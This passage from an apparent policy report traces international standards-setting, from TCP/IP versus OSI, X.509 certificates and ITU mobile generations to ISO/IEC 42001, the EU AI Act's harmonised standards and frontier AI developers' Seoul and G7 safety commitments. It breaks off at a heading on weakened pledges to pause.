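TCP/IP came out of the same debates. In 1975 an international group of researchers chaired by the American Vint Cerf submitted to the CCITT a design based on separate packets. The CCITT rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf went to work for ARPA, the US defence department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors rather than through an international committee.

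Governments mostly backed OSI. Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) even claims that the governments of almost every other country actively opposed adopting the internet. That is the winners' account, and the opposition had limits. By 1989, networks in France, Germany, Italy and several other European countries had connected to the main American research network.

The US government also chose OSI, although it had paid for TCP/IP. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), a selection from OSI's many options, and from 15 August 1990 federal agencies had to specify it in contracts for network products. But Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, told worried network managers that the rule applied only to new networks and major upgrades. Agencies could buy other protocols for the same network, and the head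 of an agency could waive the rule. NIST was not responsible for enforcing it. An agency could therefore comply by buying OSI products and keep using TCP/IP.

TCP/IP's main advantage was that it already worked. ARPA had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the version of Unix that many universities used. The software cost little or nothing, and anyone could read the specifications for free, while ISO sold paper copies of its standards. History of Computer Communications, an online history, recounts that in 1987 even the Corporation for Open Systems, an industry group set up to promote OSI, chose TCP/IP for an internal network because its computer supplier did not yet support OSI.

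Internet engineers also revised their protocols faster than the OSI committees did. An OSI standard had to pass through four formal stages, and when GOSIP took effect the committees had not finished the standards for directories, network management and some kinds of routing. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) credits start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which did not wait for these standards, with meeting the fast-growing demand from large organisations that wanted to link their computers immediately.

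TCP/IP's growing number of users then attracted others. Maathuis and Smit cite a survey of network traffic at multinational companies, in which TCP/IP products carried 15% in 1989 and an estimated 18% in 1991, while OSI products rose from 2% to 4%. TCP/IP was well ahead of OSI but not yet dominant, since nearly four-fifths of the traffic in 1991 still used neither. The number of countries using OSI stopped growing at 31 in early 1993.

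Government pressure, as well as the market, helped TCP/IP win. In 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. Two years later the National Science Foundation made TCP/IP a condition of its grants to universities for internet connections. These rules probably worked better than GOSIP because ignoring them meant losing a connection or a grant, whereas an agency that disliked GOSIP could give itself a waiver.

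Maathuis and Smit used trade press reviews from the time to examine whether the world had got stuck with the worse technology by choosing TCP/IP over OSI, and concluded that it had not. Reviewers thought OSI had better security and file transfer, but TCP/IP was cheaper, simpler and available. Maathuis and Smit did not interview the managers who made the choice, and they acknowledge that reviewers may have counted popularity as a form of quality.

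The US government gradually moved away from requiring OSI. A federal panel met to consider why the use of TCP/IP had kept growing despite GOSIP, according to Bradner's *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994). The panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs, according to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994). Its draft had proposed that agencies treat the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of engineers that maintains TCP/IP, as equal to those of ISO and ITU. NASA slides record 81 comments on the draft. American organisations favoured it by two to one, those abroad opposed it by three to one, and most standards organisations strongly disliked it. In May 1995 the government dropped the requirement to specify OSI, as NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications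 (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) announced. European governments had given up their OSI-only policies by 1994.

### X.509 and the browser makers

Parts of OSI survived. Many organisations still look up staff and accounts with a simplified version of X.500, the OSI directory standard. X.509, a companion standard that the CCITT published in 1988, now helps to protect nearly every website.

A browser that connects to a bank must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server sends it a certificate, a small file containing the bank's web address, a public key that the browser uses to check the server's identity, and an expiry date. It also carries the digital signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that has checked that the applicant controls the address. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities and accept a certificate if its signature can be traced to one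 of them.

ITU designed X.509 for a worldwide directory that nobody built. The format identified people by country and organisation, whereas a browser needs a domain name such as example.com. Netscape still used it when adding encryption to its browser in the mid-1990s, because X.509 was ready and the web had no established alternative. ITU then revised the standard so that certificates could carry extra information, including domain names. In 1999 the IETF published a profile of X.509 for the internet, which set out the fields a certificate needs and how software should check it. The IETF was refining a format that browsers already used, whereas GOSIP, also a profile, described products that agencies could hardly buy.

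Getting authorities to check their applicants properly is a restraint problem, which a common format does not solve. Careful checks cost money, and a careless authority endangers the customers of all the others because any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any website. In 2011 the authorities and browser makers agreed on minimum rules through a voluntary association, the CA/Browser Forum. The forum cannot punish anyone, but a browser maker can remove an authority from its list of trusted authorities. The browser's users then see a security warning instead of the page when they visit the websites of that authority's customers.

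Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities when the browser makers removed it. In September 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec dismissed the employees who it said had created the certificate during a test, but further searches found more than 2,000 other improper test certificates. Google told Symantec to record all its new certificates in public logs from June 2016.

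In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched these logs and found more than 100 certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Symantec traced the problem to a South Korean partner that checked applicants on its behalf. Google looked at how Symantec supervised four such partners and concluded that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that only 127 certificates were faulty and that they had harmed nobody.

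The browser makers could not drop Symantec all at once without breaking a large part of the web. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Mozilla delayed the last step in Firefox because more than 1% of the million most popular websites had still not replaced their certificates. Symantec had already sold its certificate business in 2017 to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert.

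Symantec had undergone regular audits, as the browser makers required, but outsiders found the faulty certificates by reading public logs. Browser makers take no fees from the authorities they judge, unlike the certifiers who audit companies against ISO standards. But they do have other interests. Google runs its own certificate authority, so Symantec was a competitor when Google punished it.

Browser makers can also impose rules that certificate authorities have rejected. In 2019 most authorities in the forum voted against limiting new certificates to about 13 months. Apple announced the limit for its own browser a few months later, and the authorities complied because no website owner wants a certificate that fails on an iPhone. ITU deserves some credit for the common certificate format, but it is mostly the browser makers who make authorities follow the rules.

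### Mobile generations

ITU has more influence over mobile telephony because it also administers the treaty on radio spectrum. About once a decade it sets minimum requirements for a new generation of networks, under the name International Mobile Telecommunications (IMT). IMT-2000 is better known as 3G, IMT-Advanced as 4G and IMT-2020 as 5G. Standards bodies and companies submit technologies, independent groups evaluate them, and ITU approves those that pass. The requirements for 5G, which ITU settled in 2017, include the following.

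| IMT-2020 requirement | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Peak download speed in ideal conditions | 20 gigabits per second |
| Download speed for at least 95% of users in a dense city | 100 megabits per second |
| Delay over the radio link for ordinary broadband | 4 milliseconds |
| Delay for urgent uses, such as controlling machines | 1 millisecond |
| Connected devices | 1 million per square kilometre |

The specifications from which companies build phones and masts come from 3GPP, not ITU. Standards bodies from Europe, Asia and the United States founded 3GPP as a partnership in 1998, and equipment makers and operators do most of the drafting. In a reply to a reader, the Internet Governance Project's *About that Chinese reinvention of the internet* (2020) describes 3G standards as coming largely from 3GPP, which then used ITU to some extent for global coordination.

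ITU's targets probably did not make 5G much faster than it would otherwise have been. ITU outlined the targets in 2015, but 3GPP set its own goals the following year, and some were tougher, such as a delay of half a millisecond for urgent uses. Many of the same companies took part in both bodies. Operators in South Korea and the United States launched 5G in April 2019, almost two years before ITU formally approved the technology. Developers can also use calculation and simulation to show that they meet the targets, and ITU does not check the networks that operators build.

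ITU has not been able to control the generation names either. In October 2010 it announced that only two new technologies qualified as 4G. American operators were already advertising slower networks as 4G, and in December ITU conceded that the term might apply to those as well.

The spectrum treaty gives the process more weight. Every three or four years, governments meet to amend the treaty, known as the Radio Regulations, and identify frequency bands for IMT. National regulators then license the bands to operators, and manufacturers can sell the same phone in many countries. In 2007 the backers of WiMAX, a rival to 3GPP's technology, persuaded ITU to accept it as part of IMT-2000, largely to gain a claim to bands that many regulators had set aside for 3G. Their campaign suggests that approval was more than a formality. But approval did not create demand, and most operators chose 3GPP's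 next technology, LTE. Sprint, the best-known American user of WiMAX, shut down its WiMAX network in 2016.

Operators can sometimes use a band that governments have not identified for IMT. In 2015 governments left the 28 gigahertz band off the list of candidates for 5G. The treaty already allowed mobile services in that band, so the United States and South Korea could still license it for 5G, and both did.

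ITU adopted a framework for 6G, which it calls IMT-2030, in November 2023. The framework adds uses such as detecting nearby objects by radio, and its suggested research target for peak speed is 50 to 200 gigabits per second. ITU scheduled the detailed minimum requirements for 2026. It plans to accept proposals from 2027 to early 2029 and approve technologies in 2030. 3GPP has already begun its own 6G studies. Governments will consider more frequency bands at their next radio conference, in 2027.

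### The New IP proposal

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed that ITU design a successor to the internet's protocols. The proposal's entry in the records of ITU-T, ITU's standards arm, is titled *New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019) and gives its aim as a "strategy transformation" for ITU-T. If the proposal had succeeded, work that the IETF does in open groups of engineers would have moved to ITU, whose members are governments.

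The proponents argued that the existing network, designed for telephones and computers, would not suit the factories, vehicles and satellites of the 2030s. They said each new kind of network was developing its own protocols, so the overall network could break up into thousands of "islands". New IP would connect these islands with addresses of flexible length, guarantee delivery times for uses such as remote surgery, and have built-in security.

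Sharp (2020) answered these claims in *An analysis of the "New IP" proposal to the ITU-T*, a discussion paper for the Internet Society. Engineers had designed TCP/IP to connect different kinds of network, and in 1977 they had used it to link radio, satellite and land networks. Sharp argued that adding an incompatible protocol would create the islands that the proponents wanted to avoid. Many of the security tools they asked for already existed, but some network operators had not installed them. The IETF's *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020) added that billions of small devices were already online and that the IETF saw no evidence of a need for a new top-down design.

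The two sides disagreed most over guaranteed delivery times. The proponents were right that the public internet does not offer them. Sharp replied that the IETF had standardised a way to reserve capacity in the 1990s, but that operators seldom used it across company boundaries because it was complex and they would have had to agree on how to bill each other. They would still need to agree on billing under a new protocol. Distance also limits how quickly any protocol can deliver data. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a surgeon who needs a response within a millisecond has to be less than 100 km from the patient.

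These are strong objections, though the critics had interests of their own. The IETF holds the copyright in the Internet Protocol specifications and controls changes to them, and the Internet Society supports the IETF. ETNO, which represents European telecoms operators, also declined to support New IP, and operators had a commercial reason to oppose it because they might have had to replace equipment before it had paid for itself.

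A political argument overshadowed the technical one. In March 2020 the Financial Times reported that New IP would include a "shut up command" for cutting off communications, and would build authoritarianism into the internet. Mueller and Yoo (2023), in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?*, doubt that China proposed New IP for this purpose. China already censors its internet effectively through licensing, control of the main connections and pressure on companies, so it did not need a new protocol to do so. They find it equally plausible that China wanted to help its technology industry. Their argument weakens the case for a hidden motive but does not rule it out, because a government can want both control and exports. The Internet Governance Project thought the alarm absurd, partly because governments and businesses would never agree on who should control such a command.

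Huawei renamed the proposal in July 2020 without changing its substance, according to the Internet Society. In December two ITU study groups declined to take it up and agreed to stop discussing it until at least March 2022. Parts of it still reappeared in other proposals during 2021. Mueller and Yoo attribute the defeat to objections from several member states. Governments therefore stopped the proposal from inside ITU, where such decisions depend on consensus.

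ITU never adopted New IP, so the episode does not show how an ITU standard would have affected the internet. The history of IPv6, which the IETF defined in the 1990s to provide more addresses, suggests that New IP would have spread slowly at best. Although the internet's own engineers developed IPv6, it carried only about 1% of traffic in 2013 and still has not replaced the 1981 version. China could have ordered its operators to use New IP, but as Sharp pointed out, a national mandate does not help networks in different countries work together.

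## ISO, IEC and ITU standards for AI

In 2017 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence called SC 42. It has become the main international body for AI standards, while ITU has tried to expand its own role. Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are already certified to one of SC 42's standards.

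### The committees

SC 42's members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and the American body runs the secretariat. SC 42 holds a full meeting twice a year. According to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*, the April 2026 meeting in Singapore was to bring together more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, including Americans and Chinese.

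Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, grouped AI standards by whether they cover terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing or interfaces. Standards bodies had mostly written terminology standards and were moving on to management processes. Singapore has since proposed a testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that the standard focuses on benchmarks and on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

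ITU's study groups write mainly about AI in telecommunications. A 2019 Recommendation, for example, covers building machine learning into mobile networks. ITU's AI work also includes training and advice, which its Secretary-General describes to member states in *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*. The report also notes a request for more money. Fort relays a complaint that ITU's loose procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some large American companies stopped taking part as a result.

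The three organisations held a joint summit in Seoul in December 2025. They also share a database of AI standards, which should help because there are so many. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and say that firms are unsure which ones to follow. Any standard can solve a coordination problem if everyone agrees on it, but companies first have to know which one the others are using.

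### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

In December 2023, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. It has the same structure as ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, and its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

Clause 4 requires a company to decide which of its AI systems and activities the management system will cover. Clause 5 makes top managers responsible for an AI policy. Clause 6 requires the company to assess the risks of its AI, choose how to treat them, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. Clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents, and clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans. The company must also audit itself and report the results to management (clause 9) and correct what went wrong (clause 10).

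An annex lists 38 controls, which are specific measures for dealing with the risks.

| Subject | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools and computing power a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and society |
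| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system, and keep logs |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for users and others | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keep to a system's intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Settle who is responsible for what |

A company doesn't have to use all 38 controls. It writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the ones it has chosen and justifies leaving out the others.

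An auditor reviewing a recently released model might ask for the risk assessment, the test plan, the results and the name of the manager who approved the release, then ask the engineers whether those records match what happened. If a test failed, the auditor would look for a record of what the company did about it, but does not have to test the model.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no capability threshold at which a developer must add safeguards. It does not require tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or say when a developer must withhold a model. Two developers could therefore both be certified even if one tests every model for help with pathogens and refuses to release any that fails, while the other considers the same risk, records it as acceptable, and tests only for offensive language. An auditor might question the second developer's reasoning, but the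 standard contains no limit that the developer has broken.

ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), SC 42's own ballot form for a new project, states that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for the risks specific to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

### Which developers hold certificates

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It lists the standard on a support page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and covers consumer products on a separate page. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained a certificate for four services in November 2024. One of them, Bedrock, gives customers access to large AI models, but another extracts text from scanned documents and a third transcribes speech. Google Cloud has a certificate for its AI management system,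 and Microsoft has one that covers its 365 Copilot assistant.

The companies present the certificates as confirmation of what they do, rather than as a reason they changed anything. Anthropic called its certificate "independent validation" that it had a framework for identifying and reducing risks. AWS reported that its first follow-up audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. This good result means that AWS was following its own system, but it provides little evidence of how the models on Bedrock respond to a dangerous request.

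There seems to be no independent study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 has changed any developer's practice. The certificates are recent, and researchers lack public records like the pollution data that helped them study ISO 14001, because AI developers mostly choose which test results to publish. Developers that seek certification may also have adopted the relevant practices already. Anthropic, for example, published a policy on testing for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, three months before the standard came out, so a researcher who found such tests at Anthropic today could not attribute them to the certificate.

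The motives look similar to those behind ISO's older certificates. AWS says its customers can gain assurance from the certificate, and Google Cloud mentions new regulation such as the EU's AI Act.

### From voluntary standard to European law

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The EU relies on standards to fill in the details, and the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write them. If the Commission is satisfied with the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

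Companies may prove compliance without harmonised standards, but they then have to make the case themselves. Developers of some biometric systems can assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must pay an outside body to do the assessment. A harmonised standard is therefore a condition of market access, much like an ICH guideline when a drug regulator uses it.

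CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, including permission to skip the final vote on a draft that had passed its public enquiry. The law was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, so companies faced requirements without the standards that were supposed to explain them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the requirements were postponed partly so that standards and guidelines could be ready first.

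The EU made the change through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The requirements will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. They will apply to AI built into products already covered by safety laws, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

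Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that, under an earlier version, a transition period would have begun once standards and similar specifications were available, with the rules applying to stand-alone systems by December 2027 at the latest. That would have given companies with experts on the drafting committees a reason to work slowly. The fixed dates remove this incentive, but if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them.

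CEN and CENELEC have adopted some of the ISO and IEC texts written by SC 42. The committee had a head start of several years, and a company that sells worldwide would rather follow one standard than two. But in 2024 the Commission's research centre pointed out that the international standards on risk mostly concern risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 largely decides how much risk it will accept, and a product safety law cannot leave that decision to the manufacturer. CEN and CENELEC therefore drafted a separate quality-management standard for the Act.

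They also disagree about money, because ISO and IEC sell their standards and would struggle to sell a text in Europe that the EU gives away. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest requires free access to harmonised standards, because they are part of EU law. ISO and IEC then sued the Commission over the release of standards based on their texts.

Even if these standards arrived on time, they would do little about frontier models as such, because they concern particular uses of AI. The Act covers the developers of general-purpose models in a separate chapter, where a code of practice serves in place of a standard for now.

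### China's 78 standards

Any national body can propose a project to SC 42 and offer someone to lead it. The leader organises the drafting and usually writes much of the first text, which other participants then amend. Early wording tends to survive, so countries and companies compete to lead.

On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator said that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Not all 78 are finished. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report of the same briefing, does not say how many have been published, and one of its examples, on AI in running smart cities, had only been approved as a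 project.

SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025), by an expert whom European standards bodies post to China, gives a smaller figure for one part of this work. According to its account of a July 2025 meeting of China's national AI committee, the committee's working group on fundamental and international standards had led six published international standards and submitted two more proposals. The two counts are compatible, because other Chinese groups also lead projects and the reports are 16 months apart, but six is the more reliable figure for what that group had completed.

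The 78 standards are also not evidence of what companies do. The newspaper quotes a Chinese official as saying that EU bodies have adopted one Chinese-led standard, on data quality, as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules. If so, that is real influence over the text. But a technical reference gives no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites it as a harmonised standard, and nobody has shown that developers handle their data differently because of it.

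The regulator also announced that China and several other countries had developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI, and called it the first international standards proposal on governing the technology. The guideline's title matches that of ISO/IEC TS 25568, a project that SC 42 put to a vote in October 2024. The ballot form names SC 42 as the proposer and an employee of China's Alibaba as the proposed project leader. ISS's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, a page from Serbia's standards body, dates the project's committee-draft stage to 8 May 2026. National bodies comment on a full text at this stage, and ISO also lists the project there. The ballot form set a publication target of January 2027, so the text was probably still a draft when China announced it.

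The draft's subject is closer to frontier safety than ISO/IEC 42001's. The ballot form mentions the risk that users might get help with malware or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as invented facts, leaks of private information and attacks through prompts. It also proposes that the document specify which party should deal with each risk, since the firm that adapts a model may be unable to fix a fault in its training. But SC 42 is writing guidance, which contains no requirements for certifying a company.

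### ITU's 2026 conference

ITU's member states set its agenda every four years at a plenipotentiary conference. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 members attended the latest one, which ended in Doha on 27 November 2026, and that 158 signed its Final Acts. The members agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards (mainly to improve communications networks), and help developing countries build skills (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*), but these commitments set no rules for AI developers.

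The United States had proposed amending ITU's 2022 resolution on AI, which it had helped to write, to bar ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, and to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The consultant Anthony Rutkowski criticised the proposal in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. ITU's public summary does not show whether any of these changes were adopted, and at the end of November only authorised users could open the Final Acts. Whatever the final wording, ITU would struggle to set safety rules for frontier developers against the wishes of the country where many of them are based.

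### Drafting times and model releases

TS 25568 shows how slow the process is. The vote on whether to start lasted 12 weeks. The committee draft came 18 months after the ballot form went out, apparently about nine months late, and the target for publication was 27 months after the form went out. In the first 13 of those months, Anthropic alone released Claude 3.7, Claude 4, Claude 4.1 and Claude 4.5. Fort adds that ISO normally revises a standard every five years, though a committee can start earlier.

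ICH's heart-rhythm guidelines took just as long to write, but they still worked, partly because the human heart did not change in the meantime. A list of dangerous AI capabilities, or a benchmark for measuring them, can be out of date before the national bodies vote on it.

Speed matters less for some standards. A requirement to assess the risks of each new model before release still applies as models change, which is one reason SC 42 could begin with management systems. But such a requirement lasts because it lets the company decide which risks to assess and what limits to set. If a committee added a specific test or threshold, the standard would be more demanding but would also become outdated sooner.

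ISO has quicker procedures. The ballot form offers tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, and a committee can start a less formal document, a publicly available specification, without the opening vote. That could shorten the wait to about a year, though it would not help if the members disagreed about the content.

### Should frontier safety standards be written here?

SC 42 has some advantages that a new body would need years to build. American and Chinese experts already work on the same drafts there. Certifiers and accreditation bodies can use its standards, and buyers understand the certificates. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade would also give a country that wanted to regulate AI a reason to base its rules on SC 42's standards, much as the WTO's food safety agreement does with Codex standards.

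Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and propose a standard "nutrition label" for AI that software could read and compare across borders. They point to the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which spread without a treaty because the US government demanded it from suppliers. They also cite the EU's data protection law, which companies often implement through an ISO standard on information security. Technical standards worked in both cases, but with the backing of a large buyer in the first and heavy fines in the second. The label would report bias, energy use and the origin of data, so a government could not use it to determine whether a model can help to build a weapon. Wasi and colleagues accept that security certificates are an imperfect precedent, because they cover how a company works, while an AI system may behave in ways that nobody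 saw during the audit.

There are other objections besides speed. A few companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, and they may not want to share it with a committee of rivals. Some of the science is also too immature to standardise. Fort notes that NIST listed methods for explaining how a model reaches its answers among the topics that need more basic research. Small developers, and researchers who want to check a company's claims, also have to pay to read most ISO and IEC standards.

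Fort compared three groups that could work on frontier safety standards through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The first is the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, and the third has roughly the same members as SC 42. She rated the groups using her own judgement.

| Group | Response to change | Legitimacy | Expertise |
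|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| SC 42's broad membership | Low | High | Low |

She thought safety thresholds would suit the first group, whose members have similar values and attitudes to risk, and incident response plans would suit the second. For the broad membership, she suggested standards that benefit from wide participation, such as shared methods for interpreting models. So although she supports international AI standards and considers SC 42 more promising than ITU, she would have the thresholds written elsewhere.

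Common terms and test methods help developers and governments compare results from different laboratories, and a company loses little by using the same method as everyone else. A threshold that delays a profitable model, by contrast, requires restraint. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, could publish one, but a developer that ignored it would lose at most a certificate, unless a regulator or a large customer had made meeting the threshold a condition of doing business.

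## International commitments made by AI developers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, most of the leading developers promised governments that they would set their own limits on what a frontier model may be able to do. SC 42 has not set any such limits.

At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to.

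### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signatories came from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to assess the risks of its most capable models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before training them. It also promised to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. If it could not reduce the risk enough, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company agreed to publish all this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, in a document now usually called a frontier safety framework.

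In a typical framework, a company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how it tests for them. If a model has one of these abilities, the company must add certain safeguards before release, such as better filters or stronger protection against theft of the model.

The promise not to release a dangerous model goes well beyond anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But each company sets its own thresholds for danger and can change them later.

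### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts the 20 signatories as follows.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
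| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of the twelve already had detailed policies when they signed. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, so the Seoul commitments cannot have caused either. Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the commitments were announced, and may have been preparing for the summit.

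The other nine frameworks are better evidence that the pledge had an effect. METR's March 2025 edition, a month after the deadline, listed all twelve. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had each published theirs in the first ten days of February, just before or during the Paris summit. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. The total was still twelve in METR's December 2025 update.

Some of this adoption may still be only on paper, and most of the evidence on how the companies build and test their models comes from the companies themselves.

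### Reports to the G7

Like the Seoul commitments, the G7's code for AI developers is voluntary. It came out of talks that Japan launched in Hiroshima in 2023 and lists 11 actions, including testing models before release, disclosing their limitations, sharing information about incidents and labelling AI-generated content.

In February 2025 the OECD, which monitors the code for the G7, introduced a questionnaire on how companies apply it. The questions cover seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers in full. About 20 organisations responded in the first round, many of them Japanese technology companies that do not train frontier models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine leading developers, found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not,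 although all three are based in G7 countries.

Nobody audits the companies' answers. A company can truthfully write that it asks outsiders to attack its models before release, whether it hired two people for an afternoon or fifty for two months. Because the companies all use the same format, readers can at least see which ones gave details.

### How outsiders have graded the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published its latest index of nine AI developers in July 2026. Its staff collected public documents and news reports on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each of six domains, including safety frameworks, and then averaged the domain scores.

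| Company | Seoul promise to publish a framework | Report to the G7 process | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Kept | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Kept | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Kept | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Kept | No | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Not kept | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Kept | No | D | F |
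| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Not kept | No | F | F |

Signing seems to be a weak indicator of a company's safety practices. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, received almost identical overall scores of 0.88 and 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Mistral also signed and received the lowest score.

The reviewers also thought that the published frameworks fell short of what the companies had promised. Some frameworks lacked measurable thresholds. At xAI, the institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, although such a procedure is an explicit commitment in the Seoul text. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

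These grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. The institute says it had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. Anthropic's claim to have put most of its framework into practice, for example, comes from its own survey answer. Three indicators record whether a company took part in the Seoul commitments, the G7 reporting and the EU's code of practice, so the score also depends partly on the pledges themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI.

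Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because the businesses that use such models choose their own safety controls. That may explain why Mistral has fewer safeguards, but not why it hasn't published the framework it promised.

Other researchers have used narrower scoring rules and also given low marks. In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by adopting each other's practices. These results do not independently confirm the Future of Life Institute's grades for frameworks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators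 and evidence.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined an older set of promises, which 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft, though a company that protected its models well without disclosing it would also have scored zero.

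### Weakened promises to pause

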